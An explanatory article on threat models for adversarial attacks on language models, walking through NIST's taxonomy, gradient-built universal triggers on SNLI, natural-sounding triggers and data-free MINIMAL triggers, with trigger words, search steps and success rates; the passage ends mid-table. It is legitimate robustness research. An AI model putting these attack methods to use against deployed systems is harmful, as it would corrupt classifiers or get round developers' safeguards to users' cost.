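# Threat models for adversarial attacks on language models: what access to training data, models and APIs an attacker needs

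## What an attacker can hold: data, weights, outputs and queries

An adversarial attack on a language model is a deliberate attempt to make it give an output its developer did not intend. The attacker manipulates something they control, such as the model's input text or its training examples. Some language models are classifiers, which sort texts into a few categories, as a spam filter does. Others generate text, as a chatbot does.

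*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces research on adversarial attacks through work on spam filters in 2004 and on to 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to compute misleading inputs for neural networks. The taxonomy calls an attack on a finished model "evasion" and an attack on the training process "poisoning".

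### SNLI, a task to attack

It is easiest to see what an attacker needs on a narrow task with public data. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced such a task with the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Each item has two sentences, a premise that describes a scene and a hypothesis that makes a claim about the same scene. A model must label the pair as entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, or neutral if it might be true. For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport" have the label entailment.

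Most of the premises are captions from a photograph collection. About 2,500 crowd workers, who did not see the photographs, wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. Four more annotators then judged about a tenth of the pairs, and Bowman and colleagues gave a pair a "gold" label if at least three of the five people involved agreed on it. About 2% of the judged pairs had no such majority, and experiments usually leave them out. A single annotator's label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time, only two points more often than a model that scores 87%.

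The SNLI corpus has 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs and 10,000 test pairs. A developer trains the model on the first set, compares versions of it on the second and reports results on the third. No photo caption appears in more than one set. An attacker can therefore use the development set as held-out data, meaning labelled examples from the task's distribution that the model did not train on. The Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* offers all three sets as a single free download of about 100 MB under an open licence.

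### From one input to any input

The older kind of attack works on a single input. The attacker takes one pair, say the soccer pair above, and searches for a change that makes the model answer "contradiction". The change only has to work on that pair, and the attacker has to search again for the next one.

A universal adversarial trigger is a fixed short string that pushes a model towards a chosen output when the attacker adds it to any input of a task. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted the idea from image recognition, where other researchers had already found single perturbations that spoil most pictures. They wrote the attacker's problem as

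$$\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\,L(\tilde{y},\, f(a; t))\,\big]$$

where *a* is the trigger, *t* an input drawn from the task's distribution *T*, *f* the model, *ỹ* the output the attacker wants, and *L* the loss, a measure of how far the model is from giving that output. In words: find the string that, on average over inputs, brings the model closest to the wanted answer.

Wallace and colleagues point out that an attacker with a finished trigger only needs to be able to submit an input to the target model, and that whoever found the trigger can give it to people with no technical skill. Building a trigger requires a sample of inputs from the task, or some substitute, because the formula averages over them. Much of the dispute over the danger triggers pose is about how large that sample must be and where it can come from.

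A neural network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The embeddings are part of the model, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings.

The *loss* for a classifier is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a particular label. If the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.5, the loss for that label is about 0.69; at 0.99 it is about 0.01. During training, the developer lowers the loss for the correct label by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. With the weights fixed, the attacker changes the text to lower the loss for a wrong label.

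The *gradient* gives, for each number in a word's embedding, the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Computing it exactly requires the weights, because the calculation runs backwards through the network. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, since there is no word between *man* and *men*, but the gradient still gives a rough ranking of which replacement words would lower the loss most. Without it, the attacker has to find replacements mostly by trial and error.

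### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Calling a model "vulnerable" or "robust" means little without one, because an attacker who can rewrite the weights can make almost any model fail, while one who has no access to the model can almost never do so.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the property under attack. An attacker may want to disrupt a service (availability), make the system produce wrong or attacker-chosen outputs (integrity), or extract information about the model or its data (privacy). For generative models they add misuse, in which the attacker is usually the user and wants to get round the developer's restrictions. A trigger on SNLI is an attack on integrity. A jailbreak, a prompt that makes a chatbot answer what its developer trained it to refuse, is misuse. A targeted attack must produce one particular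 wrong output, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any error.

The taxonomy uses three standard terms for how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and may only be able to send queries. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls anywhere between the two.

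For classifiers and other predictive systems, the list of attacker capabilities has six entries: control over training data, the model, test-time inputs, source code, and the labels of training examples (or no control over those labels), plus query access. The list for generative systems is shorter but adds control over resources, such as web pages, that the model will read while it works.

### The kinds of access, taken separately

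These names are useful shorthand, but each bundles several holdings that an attacker can have or lack independently.

An attacker may have the target's training set or only other examples of the same task. The difference matters to a defender because a company can keep its training set secret but cannot stop anyone from collecting film reviews or writing a few hundred caption pairs in the style of SNLI. Wallace and colleagues built their SNLI triggers on the development set, so the search itself used held-out data and none of the training pairs.

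White-box access, in the narrower sense that is most useful for comparing attacks, means having the model's weights, which lets the attacker compute gradients. Vassilev and colleagues themselves use roughly this sense when discussing evasion, where knowing the architecture and parameters is enough. An attacker with the weights can also run the model on their own machine as often as their resources allow, without a provider limiting or noticing its use.

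Query access is the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs without having its weights. Its usefulness to an attacker depends on what the model returns. With score access, the attacker sees probabilities or confidence scores. They can change a word, compare the new score with the old one and learn whether the change helped, even if the label stayed the same. With enough comparisons, they can estimate the gradient. Label-only access returns just the chosen label or text, so a change that moves a probability from 0.95 to 0.55 looks the same as one that did nothing. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks that use score access score-based and those limited to label-only access decision-based. They also note that some generative services return log probabilities or several alternative outputs, and some let the user adjust the randomness of the text or favour particular words.

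The query budget is the number of queries an attacker can send before the provider stops them or the money runs out. Recent query-only attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per input, according to Vassilev and colleagues. At 1,000 queries per input, attacking each of SNLI's 10,000 test pairs separately would take ten million queries, whereas an attacker building a universal trigger runs the search only once. A query budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the threat model also states how many inputs it must cover.

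Writing into the training data belongs under capability, and it is independent of reading the data. Anyone who downloads SNLI can read all 550,152 training pairs, but they cannot alter the copy on which a developer has already trained a model. An attacker can also realistically write into a training set without knowing much of what else is in it. Some dataset publishers distribute lists of web addresses instead of texts, and an attacker who buys a lapsed domain on such a list can replace what it serves. The taxonomy counts control of labels separately because an attacker who can insert an example may not be able to choose its label.

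### "Data-free" and "black-box" are different claims

A data-free attack uses no real examples from the target's task. "Black-box" mainly means that the attacker lacks the model's weights. An attack can have either property without the other, as the NIST names for four simple cases show.

| What the attacker holds | Data-free? | NIST name |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | No | White-box |
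| Weights, but no examples from the task | Yes | Gray-box |
| Query access and data distributed like the training data | No | Gray-box |
| Query access only | Yes | Black-box |

The attackers in the two middle rows are both called "gray-box", but stopping them requires opposite defenses. Keeping the weights private stops the attacker who has weights and no data. Keeping the dataset private does nothing to stop that attacker, although it may hinder the other one. If a threat model specifies only "gray-box" access, readers can't tell which protection is relevant.

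Published papers use these terms even more loosely. Wallace and colleagues call one of their SNLI models a black box because they never computed its gradients, but they built the attack using SNLI's development set and the gradients of two other SNLI models. The label accurately describes their access to that one model, but it could mislead readers into thinking the attacker started with nothing. "Data-free" can be misleading in the same way, since an attack that needs no examples can still depend entirely on the weights. Even the attacker in the bottom row must know something about the task, at least what an input looks like and which outputs are possible.

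### Measuring success

Accuracy under attack is the share of attacked inputs that the model still labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. If any wrong label counts as success, the two add up to 100%. In a targeted attack they can add up to less, because the model may give a wrong label other than the one the attacker wanted.

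Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 100 entailment pairs to make a model answer "contradiction", and the model answers "entailment" on 10 pairs, "neutral" on 60 and "contradiction" on 30. Accuracy under attack is 10%, but the attack success rate is only 30%. The attack works very well for someone who just wants to discredit the model, but it fails more often than it works for someone who needs that particular answer. In the best-known real case, nearly all the errors were the target answer. With the single word "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, one of the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked had 0.15% accuracy on entailment pairs and labelled 99.43% of them contradiction.

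Both measures need a baseline. That model labelled 89.46% of entailment pairs correctly without any trigger, so it got about one in ten wrong, and it may have labelled some of those "contradiction". The choice of inputs also affects the average. A trigger that made a model answer "contradiction" to everything would still leave about 33% accuracy over all of SNLI, because about a third of the pairs are contradictions.

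### Why chat models are harder to pin down

All of this is fairly easy to define and measure because SNLI has three labels and a known answer for almost every pair. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this is much harder with large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose models behind chatbots. "Harmful output" has no formal definition, so researchers often let another language model judge whether an attack worked, and many such set-ups count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if its content is harmless. The attacker's options have no natural limit either. Work on image classifiers usually allowed only small changes to a picture, while an attacker on a chat model may write anything, and some threat models also let them retrain the model. Developers rarely publish their training data, which cover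 so much of the internet that almost no clean held-out set remains. Many leading models are available only through an API, an interface for sending queries, and their developers update them without notice. A researcher who repeats an experiment may therefore be testing a different model, or the same model behind a new filter, and often cannot tell which.

Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their own view. Researchers may simply have moved from toy problems to the real one, preventing an output that should never appear in any context may be easier than getting every classification right, and newer models do seem harder to attack than older ones. They respond to the last objection that resistance to typical attacks has improved while resistance to the worst case has barely changed, though they acknowledge that the evaluations that could settle the matter are unreliable. In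 a threat model, an attack success rate measured through an API therefore applies only to the version of the system tested, on the date of the test, and under the researchers' rule for counting a success.

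## Triggers found with labelled data and gradients: SNLI, 2019

Wallace and colleagues started with the weights of two models trained on SNLI, along with about ten thousand labelled pairs that neither model had trained on. They wanted a single word that would make the models answer wrongly when placed in front of any hypothesis.

### The search

Suppose the attacker wants entailment pairs to come out as contradictions. They take a batch of *N* entailment pairs, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, and look for the word *a* that minimises the average loss towards the label they want:

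$$\min_{a}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(\text{contradiction} \mid a; t_i)$$

This is the universal-trigger objective with a batch of real pairs standing in for the whole distribution. The obvious way to solve it is to try every word in the vocabulary, but that means running the model on the whole batch once per word. Wallace and colleagues avoided most of that work by adapting HotFlip, an earlier gradient attack on single inputs. They put an arbitrary word, "the", in front of every hypothesis and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's embedding, averaged over the batch. Then they looked for the replacement that minimises

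$$(e' - e_a)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_a} L$$

where *e*ₐ is the embedding of the current word, *e′* the embedding of a possible replacement, and ∇L the averaged gradient. The product is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the attacker made the swap. "First-order" means that it assumes the slope at the current word stays the same all the way to the new one.

Real embeddings often have 300 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Say the current word has the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −2). Raising the first number by one would then raise the loss by about 0.5, and raising the second by one would lower it by about 2. There are two candidates:

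- The word at (0, 1) differs from the current word by (−1, 1), so its score is −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−2) = −2.5.
- The word at (2, 0.5) differs by (1, 0.5), so its score is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5.

By this estimate, both swaps would lower the loss, and the search ranks the first higher. The numbers are useful only for ranking swaps. If the loss is 2, for example, it can't fall by 2.5, because this kind of loss never goes below zero.

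The search therefore runs the model on the batch with each of the best *k* candidates and keeps the word with the lowest actual loss, rather than simply taking the top-ranked word. When a trigger has several words, the search does this position by position from left to right and can keep several partial triggers at once. This is called beam search, and the number kept is the beam size. For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues used 40 candidates and a beam size of 1. With a one-word trigger, this means ranking the vocabulary, trying the best 40 words, keeping the one with the lowest loss and repeating the process from that word.

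Ranking the whole vocabulary takes less computation than a single run of the model, so most of the computation goes into testing the 40 candidates. Wallace and colleagues also started the search from different random words and reached similar losses, which they took as a sign that many effective triggers exist.

### What one word did

The gradients came from two models, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Decomposable Attention model (DA). Both use GloVe, which gives each word the same embedding wherever it appears. ESIM labels 86.8% of SNLI pairs correctly, and DA labels 84.7%. Wallace and colleagues averaged the two models' gradients at each step, so that a trigger had to work on both. They held out a third model, DA-ELMo, which has the DA design but uses embeddings that change with the surrounding words. Its accuracy is 86.4%.

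They built the triggers on the development set, placed one word before the hypothesis, and measured accuracy on the test set. The table gives the first two of the five words they list for each class, and the average change in accuracy over all five.

| True label | Word added | DA | ESIM | DA-ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.46% | 89.49% | 90.88% |
| | "nobody" | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.50% |
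| | "never" | 1.07% | 0.50% | 0.15% |
| | average change, five words | −88.96 | −88.69 | −90.25 |
| Neutral | none | 79.71% | 84.62% | 83.04% |
| | "nobody" | 8.45% | 0.53% | 13.61% |
| | "sleeps" | 14.82% | 4.57% | 22.34% |
| | average change, five words | −63.66 | −80.85 | −64.07 |
| Contradiction | none | 84.80% | 86.31% | 85.17% |
| | "joyously" | 70.93% | 73.31% | 60.67% |
| | "anticipating" | 66.91% | 79.89% | 62.96% |
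| | average change, five words | −18.17 | −8.02 | −19.42 |

ESIM still got about one entailment pair in 3,000 right with "nobody" in front. The original entailment accuracy in the paper's abstract, 89.94%, is the average over the three models.

The attacker can also choose which wrong answer the model gives. The trigger "nobody" changes DA's answers on entailment pairs to "contradiction", while "championship" changes 98.40% of them to "neutral".

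Wallace and colleagues observe that DA-ELMo lost the most accuracy although they never used its gradients. This is true for entailment and contradiction pairs, but ESIM lost much more on neutral pairs. On entailment pairs, DA-ELMo lost the most mostly because it started with higher accuracy, since all three models ended up below 1% on average. Keeping DA-ELMo's weights from the attacker therefore gave it almost no protection on entailment pairs. This was an easy case of transfer, though, because DA-ELMo shares its training set with both of the attacked models and its basic design with one of them.

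All of these figures count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label the pair had before the attack, which is questionable for some trigger words. "Nobody some men are playing a sport" isn't grammatical, but a reader forced to interpret it might well take it as a denial, which would make "contradiction" the right answer. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a thesis that uses the same kind of search on a model that classifies claims, reports that the strongest triggers were often negation words such as "not" and "nowhere", which changed the meaning of the claim so that the attacker's label became correct. The thesis therefore adds a second objective that favours triggers that preserve the meaning.

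The effect of the allowed vocabulary is easier to see in sentiment analysis, where a model labels film reviews as positive or negative. Wallace and colleagues banned words from a sentiment lexicon, and their three-word trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, reran the method and got a trigger made of "sucks" and "lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. The two experiments used different models, so the gap may have more than one cause, but putting an insult at the start of a positive review arguably makes the review less positive. Wallace and colleagues describe no such ban for SNLI.

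### What the attacker needed, and where "9,000 examples" comes from

The SNLI attack rested on white-box access to ESIM and DA and on labelled held-out data.

The attack uses the true labels only to select which pairs to attack, for example all the entailment pairs. The formula contains the label the attacker wants, not the true one. An attacker with the model's weights could probably sort unlabelled pairs by the model's own answers instead, since these are right more than 80% of the time.

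*MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021), which introduces an attack that needs no data, gives stricter requirements for the earlier work. It says existing methods assume the attacker can obtain the target's training data. The attacker first trains a proxy model on those data, then uses the proxy's gradients. For SNLI, the paper puts the requirement at 3,000 examples per class, or 9,000 in all.

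Wallace and colleagues ran the SNLI search on the development set, so their 2019 paper does not support the claim about training data. They came closest to using training data on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset whose test set is hidden, where they built triggers on 2,000 examples held out from the training data and tested them on the development set. Singla and colleagues refer to 9,000 "training examples" in their text, but their table lists the same 9,000 as the size of the validation set, which is another name for the development set.

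The claim about a proxy model is partly right. Wallace and colleagues used no proxy for ESIM and DA, because they took gradients from the models they were attacking. They did not train those models for the attack either, as the instructions with their code say that the SNLI attack downloads pre-trained models, with "no training required". For DA-ELMo, however, ESIM and DA did serve as proxies, and they had been trained on SNLI's training set. The paper also mentions, as one advantage of universal attacks, that an adversary could build a trigger on "their own model trained on similar data", which is a weaker requirement than having the target's own training set.

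Wallace and colleagues give neither 3,000 nor 9,000 as a number of examples. The figures probably come from the size of the development set. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, count 9,842 examples in it, or a little under 3,300 per class, presumably after dropping the pairs without a gold label. This would also explain why Singla and colleagues list 900 examples for sentiment analysis, since the development set that Song and colleagues used for that task has 872. So 9,000 is roughly how many examples the attackers had available. Wallace and colleagues did not report how well the SNLI attack works with fewer, but later experiments with very small samples address whether it needs anything like that many.

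One experiment in the 2019 paper already used hardly any data. Wallace and colleagues also looked for a trigger that would make GPT-2, an early text generator, produce racist text. They first used collections of tweets as examples of both the output they wanted and what users might type. They then got similar results using thirty sentences they had written themselves and no sample of user inputs. The attack still needed GPT-2's weights, which were public.

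### Why one word is enough

Sentiment models are harder to fool than SNLI models. In the positive-to-negative attack, a one-word trigger reduced accuracy to 46%, and even a ten-word trigger reduced it only to 13%. A single word can bring entailment accuracy on SNLI close to zero largely because of how people wrote the dataset.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that SNLI's crowd workers relied on a few habits when writing three hypotheses for each caption. For false hypotheses, they often negated something or said that the people in the picture were asleep. For hypotheses that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause. For hypotheses that had to be true, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this. Their example caption described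 two dogs running through a field, and the model answer for entailment was "There are animals outdoors", which contains two words that turned out to be typical of entailment throughout the dataset. A *dataset artefact* is a word or pattern that predicts a label because of how the data were collected.

Gururangan and colleagues measured the link between words and labels with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

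$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here *p(w, c)* is the probability that a word and a class occur together, and *p(w)* and *p(c)* are the probabilities of each on its own. If a word occurs equally often in all three classes, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. If it occurs only in contradictions, which make up a third of the data, the fraction is 3 and the PMI is about 1.1 with natural logarithms.

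The unadjusted formula overrates rare words, because a word that appears once in the whole dataset appears in only one class. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each word's count in each class before calculating PMI. A word seen once, in a contradiction, then has counts of 101, 100 and 100 and a PMI close to zero. A word seen 1,000 times, always in contradictions, has counts of 1,100, 100 and 100 and a PMI of about 0.93.

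"Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were all strong signs of contradiction. "Cat" was too, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label. They counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody", all in contradictions.

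Both teams then tested how accurately a model could predict the label from such clues alone. They trained classifiers on the hypothesis without the premise. Because the label describes how the two sentences relate, these classifiers should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which gives about 34% accuracy on SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier reached 67.0%, and Poliak and colleagues' reached 69.00%.

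Ordinary models, which take both sentences as input, rely on the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. ESIM scored 92.6% on the easy pairs and 71.3% on the hard ones, and DA scored 92.4% and 69.4%. Wallace and colleagues later attacked these two designs.

The triggers are largely words that are strongly associated with a label in SNLI. Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI's hypotheses by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label, then checked where their triggers ranked. "Nobody" has the highest PMI for contradiction of any word, and "sleeping", "nothing" and "never" are all in the top 0.5%. The match is looser for entailment, where the triggers "conspicuous" and "environments" rank in the bottom third.

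They also took words with very high PMI for contradiction and put them in front of entailment hypotheses, without any gradient search. DA's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked", compared with 0.15% for the gradient-found trigger "nobody". Finding the high-PMI words requires only counting over a labelled dataset, with no access to any model. For this label and this model, using the weights lowered accuracy by less than four more percentage points, so attributing the whole effect to white-box access would overstate how much protection hiding the weights provides.

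That conclusion does not hold for every task. Wallace and colleagues similarly built triggers from high-PMI words for SQuAD, where a model answers a question by marking a stretch of text in a paragraph. For "where" questions, the best of twenty such triggers made the main target model give the attacker's answer 19.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for a gradient-built trigger. For "why" questions, the high-PMI triggers never worked on that model, while the gradient-built trigger succeeded 31.6% of the time.

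Papers published since 2019 still find artefacts in natural language inference data. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest contradiction features of a hypothesis-only model are still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not obviously help. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's own evaluation set and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, so GPT-4 seems to share many of the SNLI workers' habits.

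Further training can make a model resist particular triggers. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024) reports that training a model on 6,000 more pairs, half of them with trigger words in front, raised its accuracy on entailment pairs under attack from 25.78% to 90.13%. Its accuracy on ordinary entailment and neutral pairs fell by only a percentage point or two. This defends against triggers the developer already knows about. When Arockiaraj and colleagues searched for new triggers after each round of retraining, they raised a sentiment model's accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%.

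### Why contradiction resists

Models kept most of their accuracy on contradiction pairs under the 2019 attack, and later experiments found the same. Singla and colleagues built triggers on the development set as a comparison for their own method, and the best three lowered ESIM's contradiction accuracy from 79% to between 64% and 66%. Verma and Agarwal built one-word triggers on ESIM and tried them on ELECTRA-small, a newer and quite different model whose gradients they did not use. Entailment accuracy fell from 90.23% to 25.78% and neutral accuracy from 86.70% to 25.76%, but contradiction accuracy fell only from 91.06% to 83.63%.

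Wallace and colleagues suspected that word overlap was responsible. SNLI models tend to predict "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. They can learn this from the data, since Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others. A fixed trigger is the same word every time, so it can't increase the overlap for any particular pair. The prediction counts for DA fit this account. Without a trigger, DA labelled 5.10% of contradiction pairs "entailment", and each of the five listed words lowered that share. Nearly all the new errors were "neutral". Overlap thus helps to explain why triggers fail to produce "entailment", but not why they don't produce "neutral" more often.

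Verma and Agarwal argue that contradiction hypotheses already contain more giveaway words than those in the other classes, and that an added word can flip a contradiction only if it has no giveaway word. As evidence, they give the combined frequency of the five strongest giveaway words in each class: 312 for contradiction, 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment.

These totals equal the sums of the first five frequencies in each of Poliak and colleagues' word lists, and they are small. Even SNLI's development set has about 3,300 contradictions, so 312 occurrences can cover fewer than one in ten of them, yet more than eight in ten survived the attack. The explanation could still be right if many weaker clues add up, as the success of hypothesis-only classifiers suggests they do. A direct test would compare how well contradictions with and without giveaway words hold up under attack, but Verma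 and Agarwal report no such comparison.

Singla and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that a model is more robust on classes with fewer artefacts, and that contradiction is the more secure class for this reason. They base this partly on a test using words drawn from class impressions (synthetic inputs built from a model's gradients), in which words typical of contradiction did little damage when added to other classes. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 results, in which "no", "tv" and "naked" reduced DA's entailment accuracy to nearly zero and "nobody" did the same to all three models.

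The logic of the task, rather than artefacts, may explain part of the pattern. A hypothesis follows from a premise only if everything in it does, so one stray word can undo an entailment, whereas a hypothesis that is already false usually stays false when a word is added. Verma and Agarwal's results with randomly chosen words fit this explanation. Entailment accuracy dropped by 19 points to 71.20%, while contradiction accuracy, at 91.57%, was slightly higher than with no added word. If this explanation is right, contradiction accuracy holds up partly because "contradiction" is still the correct label after the word is added.

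### Longer triggers, and triggers that read like English

Contradiction loses much of its advantage when the attacker can use more than one word. Song and colleagues attacked an already trained ESIM model with triggers of three, five and eight words. They compared the 2019 search with their own method, Natural Universal Trigger Search (NUTS), which looks for phrases a person might write. For both methods, they built the triggers on the development set and measured them on the test set.

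| Trigger | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.76% | 86.52% | 79.83% |
| 3 words, 2019 search | 0.00% | 0.06% | 47.20% |
| 3 words, NUTS | 0.06% | 2.52% | 54.56% |
| 5 words, 2019 search | 0.00% | 0.00% | 13.44% |
| 5 words, NUTS | 0.03% | 2.27% | 40.07% |
| 8 words, 2019 search | 0.00% | 0.00% | 23.02% |
| 8 words, NUTS | 0.00% | 3.26% | 26.78% |

A five-word trigger found by the 2019 search lowered contradiction accuracy to 13.44%. The eight-word trigger was less effective, so the search evidently does not find the best string available. A threat model that treats contradictions as safe should therefore include a limit on trigger length. Any wrong label counts as a success in these figures, so they don't show whether the longer triggers made the model answer "entailment" or only "neutral".

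Accuracy under attack was almost identical on the development and test sets. For example, the three-word NUTS trigger for contradictions reduced accuracy to 54.58% on the pairs used to build it and 54.56% on new ones. Triggers this short can hardly overfit a sample of that size. Entailment pairs were easy to attack even without gradients. The best of 256 random three-word strings reduced accuracy to 0.36%.

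The 2019 triggers are easy to spot. One of the five-word strings in the comparison reads "alien spacecraft nothing eat no", and a filter that flags rare words or unlikely sentences could catch many like it. NUTS avoids this by adding a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a plausible phrase. The attacker puts the phrase in front of the hypotheses, measures the target model's loss on the correct label, and backpropagates it through the generator to the random numbers. They then adjust the numbers to raise the loss, staying close to the starting point so that the phrase remains fluent. Song and colleagues repeated this from 256 starting points and ranked the resulting phrases by how much they lowered accuracy and how likely they were as English, as measured with GPT-2.

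This attacker needs everything the 2019 attacker needed for a white-box target, plus a generator and a second language model, neither of which has to come from the target's developer. Song and colleagues used a generator trained on the 1 Billion Word dataset, a general text collection unrelated to SNLI, and the publicly released GPT-2. Finding a trigger took about 27 minutes on a single GPU.

The results include "he was jailed" for entailment pairs and "there is no" for neutral ones. In a study that covered both the sentiment and the SNLI triggers, human raters judged the NUTS phrase more natural than the 2019-style one 77.78% of the time. When raters judged each text alone, they rated 44.27% of the NUTS texts as natural, compared with 22.84% for the 2019-style triggers and 83.11% for ordinary text. Song and colleagues asked the raters only whether the text sounded natural, not whether a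 hypothesis that now begins "he was jailed" still follows from its caption.

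## Triggers found with the model but no data: MINIMAL

The gradient searches on SNLI all scored candidate words on real sentence pairs. Singla and colleagues asked whether an attacker who has the model's weights needs real examples. Their method, MINIMAL (short for "Mining Models for Universal Adversarial Triggers"), uses the weights to generate artificial inputs and then searches for a trigger that works on them.

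The artificial inputs are called class impressions, an idea from image recognition. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, a 2018 paper that used class impressions to attack image models, reports that earlier universal perturbations built without data fooled models less often than those built with data. This gives reason to expect that a text attack would also be somewhat weaker without data.

### Making up the examples

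To build an impression of a class *c*, the attacker starts with a meaningless sequence such as "the the the the" and changes its words until the model is confident that the sequence belongs to *c*. Formally, they look for

$$x_c = \arg\min_{x}\; L(c, f(x))$$

where *x* is a sequence of words, *f* the model and *L* the loss for class *c*. The search uses the gradient to rank replacement words, much as the 2019 trigger search did. But in 2019 the attacker changed only the trigger and left the real sentence behind it alone. Here there is no real sentence, and the attacker may replace every word of the input.

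On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the results are easy to interpret. Impressions of the positive class contain words such as "energizes" and "enthrall", and those of the negative class contain "spiritless", "ill-conceived" and "laziest".

SNLI impressions look like noise. The search builds the premise and hypothesis of each one together, from the same starting sequence. One that ESIM confidently labels entailment has the premise "gecko robed abroad teetotalers blonds pluggling sprinter speeds corks dogtrack" and the hypothesis "civilization va physical supersonic prohibits biathlon body land muffler mobility". Singla and colleagues suggest that SNLI is harder because the label describes a relation between two sentences. No sentence is typical of a hypothesis in the way that "You'll probably love it" is recognisably positive.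 They say that the SNLI impressions generally lie far from the training data.

In the second step, the attacker searches for a trigger *a* that moves the impressions of one class towards another label *ỹ*:

$$\min_{a}\; \frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x \in I_c} L(\tilde{y},\, f(a; x))$$

Here *I*ᶜ is the set of impressions of class *c*. This is the same universal-trigger objective that Wallace and colleagues used, but with made-up inputs instead of a batch of real ones.

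Triggers built on gibberish work on English, plausibly because impressions are extreme examples of what the model associates with a class. A trigger that changes the model's prediction to "negative" for a sequence full of words like "enthrall" should easily do the same for a real review that contains one such word.

Singla and colleagues used 300 impressions for SST, 400 for SNLI and 300 for the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. They compare these with 900, 9,000 and 800 real examples for the earlier method. The real-example counts seem to reflect only how much data was available, so the comparison doesn't show that 400 impressions can replace 9,000 real pairs. What matters for the threat model is that the search uses no real examples.

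### Sentiment: 93.6% to 9.6%

In MINIMAL's main result, a data-free trigger cut accuracy on positive SST reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. Using real examples, Wallace and colleagues had cut it from 86.2% to 29.1% on a model of the same type, though evidently not the same trained copy, since its initial accuracy was lower.

Both teams say they banned the words in the same sentiment lexicon, so that the search couldn't simply put an insult in front of a positive review. Yet one of the triggers that Singla and colleagues list is "useless endurance useless", and the lexicon lists "useless" as negative. The trigger for the opposite direction starts with "compassionately". Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from words that really change the text's sentiment, so the lower figure is not good evidence that impressions work better than real reviews.

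The same triggers also worked on a second SST model, which uses ELMo embeddings. Its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 32% on positive reviews and from 86.9% to 35% on negative ones.

### SNLI: as good as real data, on an easy target

For SNLI, Singla and colleagues built one-word triggers on ESIM from three sources: real pairs, full impressions, and impressions with only a hypothesis. They then tested the triggers on DA, the other model from the 2019 attack. The table lists the three best words from each source and the accuracy remaining after each was used, first on ESIM and then on DA.

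| Pairs attacked | Source of trigger | Word 1 (ESIM / DA) | Word 2 (ESIM / DA) | Word 3 (ESIM / DA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (ESIM 91%, DA 90.3%) | Real pairs | nobody: 0.06% / 0.18% | whatsoever: 0.6% / 43% | cats: 0.69% / 0.7% |
| | Impressions | nobody: 0.06% / 0.18% | no: 0.1% / 2% | mars: 0.1% / 0.3% |
| | Hypothesis-only impressions | monkeys: 0.7% / 0.54% | zebras: 0.5% / 0.39% | cats: 0.69% / 0.7% |
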